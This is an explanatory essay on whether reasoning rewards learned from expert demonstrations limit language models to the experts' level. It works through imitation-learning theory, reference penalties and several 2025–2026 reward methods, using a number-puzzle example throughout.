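# Whether rewards learned from expert reasoning stop AI systems from finding better-than-expert strategies

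## The claim and the background it needs

Language models such as those behind ChatGPT first learn to predict text that people wrote. Developers then train them further to work through hard problems step by step. One way is to collect worked solutions from experts and reward the model when its reasoning resembles theirs. Critics object that this method gives the model no extra reward for finding a strategy better than any the experts use, and might give it less reward because the strategy would look unfamiliar. They usually support the objection with board games. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo began from records of human games, while its successor AlphaZero used none and became stronger.

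When a computer can check an answer, developers can reward correctness directly, whether or not the reasoning resembles anyone's. Many tasks have no such check. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, list analytical writing, open-ended research and financial analysis among them, and note that many such fields have abundant examples of expert work. If rewards learned from that work limit a model to the experts' level, they do so on the tasks where developers have the fewest other options.

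### One puzzle and several ways to learn it

A number puzzle is enough to introduce the terms. The player must combine four whole numbers, using addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, to make 24. Cai and colleagues use a version of it in their experiments as a task where checking a solution is much easier than finding one. Given 2, 3, 4 and 6, one player might write 2 × 6 + 3 × 4, another 3 × (4 + 6 − 2), and a third 4 × 6 × (3 − 2), all of which are correct.

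A language model assigns a probability to every possible piece of text and draws from among them, so it may write one solution to the puzzle on one attempt and a different one on the next. Researchers call a model viewed this way a policy. Before its answer, the model usually writes some intermediate text, called the chain of thought. Here it might note that 4 × 6 is already 24, so the 3 and the 2 must make 1. The demonstrator (or expert, or teacher) is the person or stronger model that supplies worked solutions for the policy to learn from.

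Supervised fine-tuning makes each token (a word or a piece of one) in the demonstrator's text more probable. For a problem x and a demonstrated solution with tokens y₁ to y_T, training maximises the average of log π(y_t | x, y_<t), the log-probability that the policy π gives each token given the problem and the preceding tokens. This objective does not measure whether an answer is correct. If the demonstrator wrote 2 × 6 + 3 × 4, training raises the probability of that line and gives no credit to 4 × 6 × (3 − 2), which also equals 24. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) adds that once the model's own text strays from the demonstrated path, the model has no explicit objective for comparing alternative steps or recovering from errors.

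In reinforcement learning, the policy makes its own attempts, each attempt receives a number called the reward, and training makes the highly rewarded attempts more likely. What the policy learns therefore depends on where the reward comes from. For the puzzle, a few lines of code can check that an answer uses each of the four numbers once and comes to 24. Such a procedure is called a verifier, and the score it gives is an outcome reward. It accepts all three solutions above and does not use the demonstrator. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model with this kind of reward.

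Inverse reinforcement learning runs the problem backwards. It starts from behaviour that someone takes to be good and looks for a reward that would explain it. Fanconi and colleagues treat the expert as approximately optimal under some unknown reward R, and set up a contest over the quantity

E_expert[R(y)] − E_policy[R(y)],

the average reward of the expert's solutions minus that of the policy's. One part of the training adjusts R to widen the gap, so that expert solutions score higher. The other part adjusts the policy to narrow it. Cai and colleagues obtain the reward from a critic, a role that they give to the same language model that serves as the policy. The critic sees an expert's answer and the policy's answer to the same question and must pick out the expert's, or declare a tie. The policy earns its reward when the critic picks wrongly, with partial credit for a tie. Any score of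 this general kind, which rises as an output comes closer to a demonstrator's work or passes for it, is an imitation-derived reward.

One correct solution to the puzzle is as good as another, but one strategy is better than another if it solves more puzzles. The solution for 3, 3, 8 and 8, for example, is 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3), which passes through the fraction one-third. A policy that tries fractions as well as whole numbers will solve puzzles like this that a demonstrator who always keeps to whole numbers cannot. A verifier rewards such a solution the first time it appears. There is no obvious reason for an imitation-derived reward to do the same, because a chain of thought full of thirds looks like nothing in the demonstrator's record, and a critic could identify it as the policy's work on that ground alone. A critic that did the arithmetic itself might respond differently, so how far the objection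 holds in practice depends partly on what the critic has learned to attend to.

### Silver and Sutton's argument

The best-known statement of the wider case is *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), by the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton. Silver led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, and Sutton is one of the field's founders and a winner of the 2024 Turing Award. They argue that AI has relied too heavily on human data. They accept that imitation is enough to reproduce many human abilities to a competent level, but they think it probably cannot produce superhuman ability across many important tasks on its own, because new theorems and technologies are not in anything people have written so far.

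Silver and Sutton mainly object to what they call human prejudgement, in which an expert scores an action that the system proposes before anyone has seen what it leads to. For example, an expert who reads a cake recipe can reward only the qualities they already know to look for. A recipe that works for some reason the expert underrates will score badly, and training will steer the system away from it. Silver and Sutton write that prejudgement "usually leads to an impenetrable ceiling on the agent's performance". They would replace such scores with "grounded" rewards, which measure consequences, such as exam results for a language tutor, resting heart rate and sleep for a health assistant, or tensile strength for a system that designs materials. People can also supply grounded rewards if they judge an action by its result, as when someone eats the cake and reports whether it was tasty.

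Silver and Sutton extend the point from actions to reasoning. A system that imitates human thought may inherit its errors. If trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago, it might have reasoned about a physical problem in terms of spirits in things; from 1,000 years ago, in terms of God; from 300 years ago, in terms of Newtonian mechanics; and from 50 years ago, in terms of quantum mechanics. To move past each way of thinking, people had to form hypotheses, run experiments and observe the results. They say that a system that doesn't test its ideas against the world in a similar way becomes "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

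The people who overturned the old physics had grown up on it. Learning a flawed method from their teachers did not trap them, because they also had experiments that could count against it. The danger is therefore having no signal except agreement with the teachers. In mathematics the additional signal need not be an experiment, since arithmetic is enough to check that 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3) is 24. Sutton accepts a similar distinction. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, raised the success of language models at olympiad problems, Sutton replied that mathematics is different from learning about the physical world and closer to standard planning, since a system can have the goal of finding a proof.

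Sutton, in *AI Creativity and Discovery*, a talk recorded for a meeting on science and mathematics, describes the missing ingredient more exactly. Discovery takes variation, evaluation and selective retention, which means trying many things, seeing which work, and keeping those. A model trained only on examples has plenty of variation because its outputs are partly random, so it will occasionally produce a solution that no demonstrator would have written. But nothing in it marks that solution as worth keeping, so on Sutton's account its output can be novel or good but not both at once. This is a strong argument against plain supervised fine-tuning. It applies less directly to inverse reinforcement learning, where a critic evaluates the policy's attempts and training retains the ones it scores highly. The dispute there is over what standard the critic applies and whether that standard can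 ever rank something above the demonstrator's own work.

Silver and Sutton state the limit more strongly in some places than in others. When discussing ratings, they qualify it with "usually". Later, writing about reinforcement learning that relies on human judgement and human reasoning, they say without qualification that "agents cannot go beyond existing human knowledge". That cannot be true of every use of human data, as their own example of AlphaProof shows. AlphaProof, the DeepMind system that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, began with around a hundred thousand formal proofs written by mathematicians. Through reinforcement learning, it then generated a hundred million more by working with a formal proving system. Silver and Sutton reasonably present it as a success for learning from experience, but it also shows that starting from human examples did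 not prevent the system from going further.

Their argument is also mostly about experts who rate what a system has done, whereas the claim about reasoning rewards concerns experts who supply finished solutions and a reward that measures resemblance to those solutions. A rater can often recognise good work that they could not have produced. The demonstrator who thinks only in whole numbers could confirm with a little arithmetic that 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3) makes 24, but their old solutions would contain nothing like it. A reward built from demonstrations might therefore have a lower ceiling than one built from the same expert's ratings. However, developers can choose demonstrations that have already proved successful, such as a recipe that diners liked or a proof that survived scrutiny, so the choice of examples can bring in some knowledge of consequences. An argument about ratings therefore does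 not settle the matter for demonstrations in either direction.

### Starting point, reward and reference penalty

Human examples can hold a learner in three places, and the effects can be quite different.

Training on human text or worked solutions gives the policy its initial probabilities, which a later outcome reward can change. A good start helps because the policy gets some answers right early on, which gives the reward something to reinforce. Patel put this case to Sutton. A narrow start can also do harm. If the initial policy writes the fraction solution once in a million attempts, and training samples a few dozen attempts per puzzle, that solution will almost never appear for the verifier to reward. Sutton replied that starting from human knowledge isn't bad in principle, but that "in practice, it has always turned out to be bad". He guessed that this was because researchers become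 psychologically locked in to the human-knowledge approach. His answer is a generalisation about how research has gone, which is a weaker claim than saying there is a limit on what a training method can reach.

Silver's current startup, Ineffable Intelligence, rejects even an initial stage of learning from humans. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* that the startup, valued at $5 billion, wants to build superintelligence with the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing systems. Two of its investors, Huang and Lin, summarize the plan in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* as "No pre-training. No imitation."

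Human examples can also provide the reward itself, in which case they influence the policy throughout training. Further training can move a policy away from its starting point, but an imitation-derived reward keeps pulling it towards the demonstrator. Strictly, the claim that a learner gets no extra reward for surpassing its teachers applies only to this case.

The remaining possibility is a reference penalty, a deduction from the reward for moving away from a fixed starting model. Developers commonly add one to keep training stable. They usually measure the distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over the policy's own outputs, of the logarithm of the probability that the policy gives an output divided by the probability that the reference model gives it. Cai and colleagues state what the best policy looks like under a reward r with such a penalty:

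π*(a | q) = π_ref(a | q) · exp(r(a, q) / β) / Z(q).

Here q is the question, a the answer, π_ref the reference model, β the strength of the penalty, and Z(q) a number that makes the probabilities add up to one. The best policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows with the answer's reward.

In the puzzle with 3, 3, 8 and 8, suppose a verifier gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, and the reference model finds the fraction solution once in a thousand attempts. With a weak penalty, β = 0.1, the factor is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and the best policy gives the right answer about 96 percent of the time. With a strong penalty, β = 1, the factor is only about 2.7, and the best policy is right less than 0.3 percent of the time. The reward is the same in both cases, and none of it comes from experts. So even when the reward is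 perfect, a reference penalty can keep a policy close to human habits or hardly restrain it, depending on the β that developers choose. Only an answer to which the reference model gives a probability of exactly zero is out of reach at every value of β.

Arguments about the ceiling often treat these cases as one. The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*, a press account of the Silver and Sutton essay, presents the limited supply of human text, human ratings, and imitated chains of thought as parts of a single limit. Actual systems combine the three anchors in different ways. AlphaProof had a human starting point and a reward from a proof checker. The method of Cai and colleagues starts from a pretrained language model, rewards the policy for passing as the expert, and subtracts a KL penalty. If a model trained this way fell short of its experts, that result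 alone would not show which anchor had limited it. The comparison between AlphaGo and AlphaZero is hard to use as evidence about reasoning rewards for a related reason, since AlphaGo started from human games but then learned from winning and losing.

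## Why the best policy under an imitation reward is the demonstrator

An imitation-derived reward favors policies that resemble the demonstrator, so it seems obvious that the best policy under that reward is the demonstrator itself. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) proves this under ideal conditions for adversarial methods, which train a policy and a critic against each other. The details of the proof show what would have to change for a learner to arrive at a better policy than the demonstrator's. The experiments used simulated robots, but the core of the argument compares only two sets of probabilities, so it applies equally to written solutions.

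### What the ideal critic measures

Take a single problem. The demonstrator writes a particular solution with probability pE, and the policy writes the same solution with probability pπ. The critic sees equal numbers of solutions from each side and gives every one a number D, its estimate of the probability that the demonstrator wrote it. Training scores the critic by log D when the demonstrator did write the solution and by log(1 − D) when the policy did. Over many appearances of this solution, the critic's score is proportional to

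pE · log D + pπ · log(1 − D).

The score is highest where its slope, pE/D − pπ/(1 − D), equals zero, which gives

D = pE / (pE + pπ).

*On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Chirra, Teoh and colleagues, 2025) gives this derivation in full. The ideal critic's output, D, depends only on how often the demonstrator and the policy each write a given solution. If the demonstrator writes it three times as often as the policy, D is 3/4, whether the solution is right or wrong.

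Developers then turn D into a reward for the policy. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used log D − log(1 − D). With the ideal critic, this becomes

log(pE / pπ).

The reward is positive for anything the policy does less often than the demonstrator and negative for anything it does more often. Its average over the policy's own solutions is minus the KL divergence of the policy from the demonstrator, the same measure developers use in reference penalties. KL divergence is zero when two distributions match and positive otherwise. So as long as the critic stays accurate as the policy changes, the highest possible average reward is zero, and only a policy that matches the demonstrator exactly can earn it.

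Other reward formulas give the same result. Ho and Ermon's own reward is log(1 + pE/pπ), which is always positive but also rises with pE/pπ. The policy stops moving probability between solutions only when they all earn the same reward, and so have the same pE/pπ. Since pE and pπ each sum to one over all solutions, that ratio must be one.

Ho and Ermon also prove a more general result that does not depend on having a critic that guesses who wrote what. Suppose a developer infers a reward from an expert's behaviour, choosing among all possible rewards with no preference for any kind, and then trains a policy on that reward with a bonus for varied behaviour. The policy will take each action in each situation exactly as often as the expert does.

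Ho and Ermon's experiments aimed only to match the expert. They scaled their scores so that the expert got 1 and a random policy got 0. On the hardest of nine control tasks, a simulated humanoid, their method matched the expert with every amount of data they tried, while supervised copying never scored above 0.6. When the demonstrator is good and the learner is poor, a reward that leads to an exact copy is very useful. Chirra and colleagues likewise searched for better reward formulas by measuring how closely each trained policy matched the expert's behaviour. A policy could score lower on this test because it had found a better strategy.

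### A better method that the demonstrator rarely uses

Suppose the demonstrator has two methods for a certain kind of problem. They use method A 99 percent of the time, and it solves 60 percent of the problems when they use it. They use method B the other 1 percent of the time, and it solves 90 percent. Overall, they solve 60.3 percent. They may favor A because they learned it first and never counted how often each method works.

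A policy that uses each method half the time solves 75 percent of the problems, which is much better than the demonstrator. Its reward is log(0.99/0.5), about +0.68, for A and log(0.01/0.5), about −3.91, for B, so training moves it towards A. If it overshoots and uses B only once in a thousand attempts, the reward for B becomes log(0.01/0.001), about +2.30, and training moves it back. It settles at 1 percent B and a success rate of 60.3 percent. The reward favours B only until the policy uses it as often as the demonstrator did, and penalises any use beyond that.

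Showing the critic whether each attempt succeeded would not help. The demonstrator succeeds using B in 0.9 percent of attempts and the evenly split policy in 45 percent, so the ratio is still 0.02 and the reward is still −3.91. For the ideal critic, success and failure with B are equally strong evidence that the attempt came from the policy.

Selecting the demonstrations can help, but how much depends on what the critic sees. If developers keep only the demonstrator's correct solutions, B's share of the record rises only to about 1.5 percent. The gain is much larger if, in addition, each problem has a single right answer and the critic sees answers without the working. Every answer in the record is then right, so a wrong answer must have come from the policy, and the policy comes closest to the record by using B every time. It then solves 90 percent of the problems, because the critic has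 in effect become a verifier. This could happen in practice, since the critic that Cai and colleagues train sees answers and not chains of thought. Under the theorem, the policy will match the demonstrator in whatever the critic can see, and developers have some choice over what that is.

A small record can have the opposite effect. Ho and Ermon point out that a policy that exactly matched a finite set of examples could never do anything absent from them. Fifty solutions from this demonstrator would have about a 60 percent chance of not including B, the better method, and a policy that exactly matched such a set would never use it. Ho and Ermon therefore replace exact matching with a penalty that grows smoothly as the policy departs from the record.

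### What a reference penalty does instead

An outcome reward moves the same policy in the opposite direction, toward B. If the expected reward for each method is its success rate, B gets 0.9 and A gets 0.6, however often the policy uses them. Training therefore ends with the policy using B every time and succeeding 90 percent of the time. The demonstrator's habits affect the starting policy and how long training takes, but not the final policy.

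A reference penalty makes those habits matter again. Suppose supervised fine-tuning has given the reference model the demonstrator's split of 99 to 1, and suppose the policy can choose a method but has no other influence on whether it works. With each method's success rate as its reward, the best policy's odds of B over A are

(0.01 / 0.99) · exp(0.3 / β),

where 0.3 is the difference between the two success rates. At β = 0.1, the policy uses B about 17 percent of the time and solves about 65 percent of the problems. At β = 0.03, it uses B more than 99 percent of the time and solves just under 90 percent.

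The penalty is therefore a soft limit, and even at a fixed β the policy uses B more as B's advantage grows. Exact matching is a hard limit because it doesn't depend on B's advantage, so the matching policy would still use B 1 percent of the time even if B solved every problem.

Some systems have both an imitation-derived reward and a reference penalty. With the log-ratio reward, the best policy is a weighted geometric average of the demonstrator and the reference model, with weights of 1/(1 + β) and β/(1 + β). Success rates still don't affect it. Suppose training starts from the reference model, a general language model that uses B 20 percent of the time. At β = 0.1, the trained policy uses B about 1.3 percent of the time, which is slightly better than the demonstrator. That small gain comes from the starting model, and training has removed nearly all of that model's tendency to use B.

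### Self-play against human responses

*Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) applies adversarial imitation to a language model and acknowledges the ceiling. In each round of its method, SPIN, the current model answers prompts that already have good responses. Training then produces a new model that gives the existing responses more probability relative to those its predecessor wrote. The new model writes the responses used for comparison in the next round. Chen and colleagues took the idea of self-play from systems such as AlphaGo Zero, where the rules of Go determine the winner. In SPIN, a model wins by distinguishing its predecessor's responses from those in the dataset.

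Under ideal conditions, each round changes the model's probabilities according to

p_new ∝ p_old · (p_data / p_old)^(1/λ),

where p_data is the distribution that the existing responses came from and λ sets the size of the step. The model gives more probability to whatever it underuses relative to the data and less to whatever it overuses, and the process stops only when the two distributions are equal. The rule would make the evenly split policy worse. With λ = 2, that policy would use B 9 percent of the time after one round, 3 percent after two and less than 2 percent after three, and its success rate would fall from 75 percent towards 60.3.

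The model in the experiments improved, presumably because it started out worse than its data. Chen and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter model that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning on the same collection of conversations. Over four rounds of self-play, its average score on six standard tests rose from 58.14 to 63.16. The first round added 2.66 points, the second 1.32, and the last two together about one. More supervised fine-tuning on the same data barely helped, even though its objective has the same optimum as SPIN's. The self-play rounds moved the model closer to that shared optimum.

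The shrinking gains are what one would expect from a model approaching its ceiling, but they are weak evidence for one, because a small model training repeatedly on the same 50,000 prompts might level off before it matched the demonstrator. The theorem is better evidence. Chen and colleagues write that a fixed target distribution generated by humans "inherently imposes a ceiling on the performance of fine-tuned LLM". In their experiments the demonstrator was also a language model, since the conversations came from OpenAI's systems. They suggest getting past the ceiling with a target that changes over time, but leave open the hard question of where a better target would come from.

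### Inferring the goal behind the behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning originally aimed to do more than match the demonstrator. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell wanted to recover the reward that an agent is trying to maximise. They regarded this reward as "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*).

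Defenders of learned rewards have a good reply to the ceiling argument, which is that a learned reward can capture the demonstrator's goal without the demonstrator's habits. Suppose the demonstrator uses method A out of habit but wants to solve problems. A procedure that recovered this goal would give the policy a reward of 0.6 for A and 0.9 for B, so the policy would choose B. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) draw much the same distinction in their survey, *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*. They say that imitation learning is not generally meant to outperform the expert, but that a policy trained on a recovered reward may match the expert or even do better.

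Demonstrations fit many different goals. A reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour, because no behaviour then earns more than any other. To choose among the rewards that fit, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* proposes choosing one that separates the observed behaviour as sharply as possible from the alternatives. This is sensible if the demonstrator is already doing the best thing. If they aren't, the method favours a reward under which their behaviour looks much better than every alternative, including those that are in fact better.

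A more realistic assumption is that people mostly choose well but make random mistakes. In the usual version, a person chooses each option with probability proportional to the exponential of its value. Someone who picks A 99 times as often as B must then value A more highly by log 99, or about 4.6 units. This method interprets a consistent bias as a preference, so it ranks A above B even though B is better. A policy that maximised the inferred reward would use A every time and solve 60 percent of the problems, slightly fewer than the demonstrator.

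Fu and colleagues ran into a similar problem. The simplest version of their method learns a reward equal to the logarithm of the expert's probability for each action. They report cases in which this reward "simply encourages mimicking the expert policy" and fails when the environment changes. Ho and Ermon's method doesn't even produce a reward like this one, because the ideal critic gives D = 1/2 for everything once the policy matches the expert. Nobody can then use the critic to tell good work from bad.

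### Which ambiguities matter

Some of the ambiguity doesn't affect which strategy is best. For example, a reward for solving number puzzles might add a bonus whenever the working reaches a particular intermediate number and subtract it as soon as the working moves on. The two changes cancel, so the best strategy stays the same. Researchers call such changes potential shaping, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends an older result about them to describe every change to a reward that leaves the best policies unchanged. If the reward had the right goal before shaping, a learner that maximises the shaped version can still surpass the demonstrator.

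Shaping causes trouble when the environment changes, because the payments may no longer cancel. Fu and colleagues found a way to remove it under certain conditions, mainly that the true reward depends only on the situation reached, not on the action taken. Policies trained on the resulting rewards did well, or nearly as well as possible, in environments different from the expert's. A learner can then succeed where copying the expert's habits would fail. But their theory assumes that the demonstrations come from an optimal policy, which can't be improved on in the original environment. Fanconi and colleagues make nearly the same assumption about their experts.

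Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a more important ambiguity. They treat behaviour as the result of a goal and a planner, which turns the goal into actions and includes all the person's biases. An observer sees only the behaviour. A demonstrator who uses A 99 percent of the time may want solutions but plan badly, may plan perfectly and like using A, or may want to fail but be bad at failing. All three would produce the same record. More demonstrations would not distinguish them, because the ambiguity remains even for an observer who knows the demonstrator's whole policy.

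Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simple explanations does not rule out the strange ones. A reward that is 1 for doing what the demonstrator does and 0 for anything else takes little more to describe than the behaviour itself, so it is among the simplest explanations. A realistic account of a person's goals and biases is longer, and for any such account there is another of similar length in which the person has the opposite goal. A search for the simplest explanation is therefore likely to find a reward for imitation, which limits the system to the demonstrator's performance.

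This result concerns only what can be inferred from behaviour alone. People infer one another's goals every day, and Armstrong and Mindermann's explanation is that they share assumptions about what others want and what counts as a mistake. Developers could build in such assumptions. For a mathematics problem, they can assume that the demonstrator wanted a correct answer, which gives them a goal that a verifier can check. But that goal comes from the assumption, and the demonstrations add very little. For a financial analysis, developers can safely assume that the expert wanted to write a good one, but that assumption doesn't specify how to score a new analysis. The reply from inverse reinforcement learning is therefore weakest for the tasks where developers most want to use learned rewards.

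Recent work has tried to drop the assumption of an optimal demonstrator. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) finds that uninformative rewards, such as one that is the same everywhere, still fit the data, and it considers ways to exclude them. One is to penalise rewards that make actions no demonstrator took look optimal. This reduces the ambiguity, but it also counts against any new strategy. Another is to add a baseline policy known, or assumed, to be much worse than the demonstrators, and to choose the reward that most clearly separates the demonstrators from the baseline. This seems more promising for a learner meant to surpass the demonstrators, because the baseline gives some information about which direction is better.

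Knowing which direction is better also matters when a policy is trained to match an expert. Ho and Ermon's general result allows any reward. Some older methods consider only a short list of rewards, built from features that developers choose in advance, and look for a policy that does at least as well as the expert on all of them. If the only reward on the list is the share of problems solved, the policy can use method B and beat the demonstrator by almost 30 percentage points. If the list also includes the share of problems failed, the policy has to solve exactly 60.3 percent, because solving more would lower its second reward below the expert's and solving fewer would lower its first. Ho and Ermon count short lists as a weakness, since a policy trained with one may fail to imitate the expert. For surpassing the expert, a short list is an advantage, provided that developers know which features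 matter and whether more or less of each is better. Methods such as T-REX try to learn the direction from demonstrations that someone has ranked from worse to better.

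## How rewards are built from expert reasoning, and how well they work

With a perfect critic, a fully trained policy would reproduce the expert's own mix of methods. Real critics make mistakes, and some reward methods compare only part of the expert's work or use no critic. These details determine whether a correct solution that no expert would have written receives any reward. Four methods from 2025 cover much of this range. One scores the wording of each step, one uses only the expert's final answer, and two train critics. Tests of all four used small models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters.

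### Similarity to the expert's steps

The most literal of these rewards comes from Deng, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reinforcement Learning*. They wanted to train small models on problems so hard that the models almost never reach a correct answer, which leaves an outcome reward with nothing to reinforce. They cut each expert solution into numbered steps. For each step, the policy sees the problem and the expert's earlier steps, thinks for as long as it likes in a private passage, and then writes the next step. The reward is

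R = 2M / T,

where T is the combined length of the policy's step and the expert's, and M is the length of the text they share. A program finds M by taking the longest matching stretch and then looking for more matches on either side of it. Identical steps score 1, steps with nothing in common score 0, and output in the wrong format scores −1. The private passage doesn't count.

Suppose the expert solved the puzzle with 2, 3, 4 and 6 by writing 2 × 6 + 3 × 4, and each number or symbol counts as one element. The other two correct solutions, 4 × 6 × (3 − 2) and 3 × (4 + 6 − 2), both score 0.375. The answer 2 × 6 + 3 + 4 equals 19 instead of 24, but it scores 0.86 because it differs from the expert's solution by only one symbol.

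This reward can be even more conservative than exact matching. For the demonstrator who used method A 99 percent of the time, the best policy under this reward would use A every time, provided the two methods' written steps look different, because steps from A are closer on average to what the demonstrator wrote. Exact matching would have kept the 1 percent of B. The policy's private passage can contain any reasoning, but the policy still has to write down what the expert would have written. Every exercise also starts from the expert's partial solution, so the policy never practises finishing a solution that it began in its own way. Deng and colleagues found that results improved further when they also gave the policy the title of the expert's next step.

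The method works for getting a weak model started. Deng and colleagues used it to train a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 1,000 hard questions with solutions by DeepSeek's R1. The model's average score on four mathematics benchmarks rose from 24.6 to 27.6. Supervised fine-tuning on the same material lowered the score to between 16 and 17, and training with an outcome reward left it at 24.5. The best result, 28.3, came from training on step similarity first and an outcome reward afterwards. These differences are small, and some of the tests are short. The 2024 AIME, an American competition, has only 30 problems, so the improvement from 13.3 to 16.7 percent in the model's single most likely answers means it solved one more problem.

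The gains were larger in software engineering, where the expert was Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When given the files that needed changing, the trained model fixed 14.8 percent of the bugs in a standard test, compared with 8.4 percent for a model trained by supervised fine-tuning.

Neither result is much evidence about whether there is a ceiling, because the students scored so far below their teachers. *s1* (2025), which introduced the set of 1,000 questions, lists R1's score on AIME 2024 as 79.8 percent. The student averaged about 13 percent. Deng and colleagues write that distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, "imposes a performance ceiling on the student", but they don't discuss whether their own reward does too.

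### The probability of the expert's answer

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, leave the expert's reasoning out altogether. Their method, VeriFree, needs only questions with short reference answers. The policy reads a question x and writes its own reasoning z. The training program then puts the reference answer y* where the policy's answer would have gone, and measures how probable the policy finds it:

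R(z) = π(y* | x, z).

If only one string of text counts as correct, this reward equals the probability that the policy would have gone on to answer correctly. Its average is therefore the same as that of a reward from an exact-match verifier, but it is less noisy. Reasoning that leads to the right answer 70 percent of the time receives 0.7 on every attempt, whereas a verifier would give it 1 or 0 depending on which answer the policy sampled.

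This reward does not penalize an unfamiliar route to the reference answer, but it does penalize a correct answer that differs from the reference. If the reference for the puzzle is 2 × 6 + 3 × 4, a policy that has worked out 4 × 6 × (3 − 2) = 24 will give the reference very little probability, so its correct reasoning will receive almost no reward. When answers are short, they mostly differ in format, such as 1.6 instead of 8/5. Zhou and colleagues found that crediting equivalent answers in mathematics helped slightly.

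The problem is worse when the expert's reference answer is wrong. Reasoning that shows clearly why the expert made a mistake makes that answer less probable, so the reasoning scores lower than muddled reasoning that leaves the question open.

Zhou and colleagues trained on about 61,000 questions from many subjects and tested on separate multiple-choice exams. On MMLU-Pro, which covers fields from law to physics, their 8-billion-parameter model's score rose from 59.8 to 67.2 percent. A version trained with a small language model as the verifier reached 65.9. In the same order, the scores were 63.5 and 63.0 at 4 billion parameters, and 46.9 and 47.0 at 1.7 billion. The two methods worked about equally well, as one would expect, since both use the same reference answers. The experiment shows that developers can do without a separate model to compare answers, but they still need good reference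 answers.

This kind of reward is of little use for long answers, because the probability of one particular poem is close to zero whatever reasoning the policy produces. Cai and colleagues tried two variants, based on the logarithm of the probability and on a related measure called perplexity. The better variant raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on DeepMath, a large set of mathematics problems, from 44.2 to 49.3 percent. It raised the share of the model's poems that beat an expert's only from 1.2 to 3.9 percent. On the number puzzles, a smaller model went from 2.0 to 2.2 percent. Cai and colleagues suspect that this model was too weak at the start to give an informative signal. The result may also reflect the fact that many puzzles have several solutions and the reward counted only one as correct.

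### Agreement with the expert's answer

Fanconi and colleagues' method, R-AIRL, trains a critic on whole reasoning traces. They argue that a critic trained only to separate expert traces from policy traces would learn to recognise style, so they sort the traces by their answers instead. The positive examples are the expert's traces and any policy traces that reach the expert's answer. The negative examples are policy traces that reach a different answer and copies of expert traces with planted errors. In arithmetic, a program plants these errors by flipping signs or changing numbers. For multiple-choice questions, ChatGPT writes plausible arguments for the wrong options.

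The critic reads a trace and estimates D, the probability that it belongs with the positive examples. The reward is log D − log(1 − D), as in the method of Fu and colleagues. The critic can give a score at every token, at every fifteenth token, or only at the end.

This arrangement accepts a new route to the expert's answer but rejects a correct answer that the expert missed. Suppose the task is to make 24 from 3, 3, 8 and 8, and the expert gave up and wrote something that doesn't equal 24. A policy trace ending in the correct answer, 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3), is then labelled a negative example. That label trains the critic to score the trace low. But the critic doesn't see the expert's answer when it scores a trace, so it might still score this one well if it has learned from other problems what sound arithmetic looks like.

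Fanconi and colleagues tested three models on three datasets. With the best spacing of scores for each setting, R-AIRL beat supervised fine-tuning in seven of the nine settings. The exceptions were Llama 3.1 on MMLU-Pro and on MedReason, a set of medical exam questions. R-AIRL scored 1.2 to 5.2 percentage points below an outcome reward in all nine settings, although some confidence intervals overlap. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, Qwen2.5-7B scored 70.1 percent after supervised fine-tuning, 85.8 with R-AIRL and 89.0 with the outcome reward.

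The 85.8 percent result came from scoring only the end of each trace. With a score at every token, the same model reached 38.4 percent, far worse than supervised fine-tuning. Fanconi and colleagues report that with more frequent scores, the learned reward was more likely to rise without a lasting improvement in accuracy.

An ablation (a test that removes one part of a method) shows that R-AIRL depends heavily on comparing answers. With a smaller model on GSM8K, accuracy was 56 percent when the critic learned from answer agreement and 31 percent when it didn't. Removing answer agreement, which leaves the version closest to pure imitation, also lowered the correlation between the reward and correctness from 0.47 to 0.18.

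The expert's answers in GSM8K are also the correct answers, so checking for agreement with the expert also checks for correctness. Fanconi and colleagues describe the method as free of external verifiers, but in their algorithm outline they label the sorting step as based on "answer correctness". R-AIRL therefore had much the same information as the outcome reward in this test, but it passed that information through a critic and scored a few points lower.

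In return, developers get a critic that can judge new attempts when nobody has supplied an answer. When it picked from 16 attempts, it was more accurate than a random choice in 26 of 27 settings. It could also locate a planted error to within seven tokens up to 86 percent of the time, against 56 percent by chance. The second result is less impressive than it sounds, because the test used the same sort of errors the critic had trained on.

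### Picking out the expert

RARO (Cai et al., ICML 2026) is the closest of the four to the adversarial methods in the theory. Its critic compares the expert's answer with the policy's and writes out its reasoning before picking one or declaring a tie.

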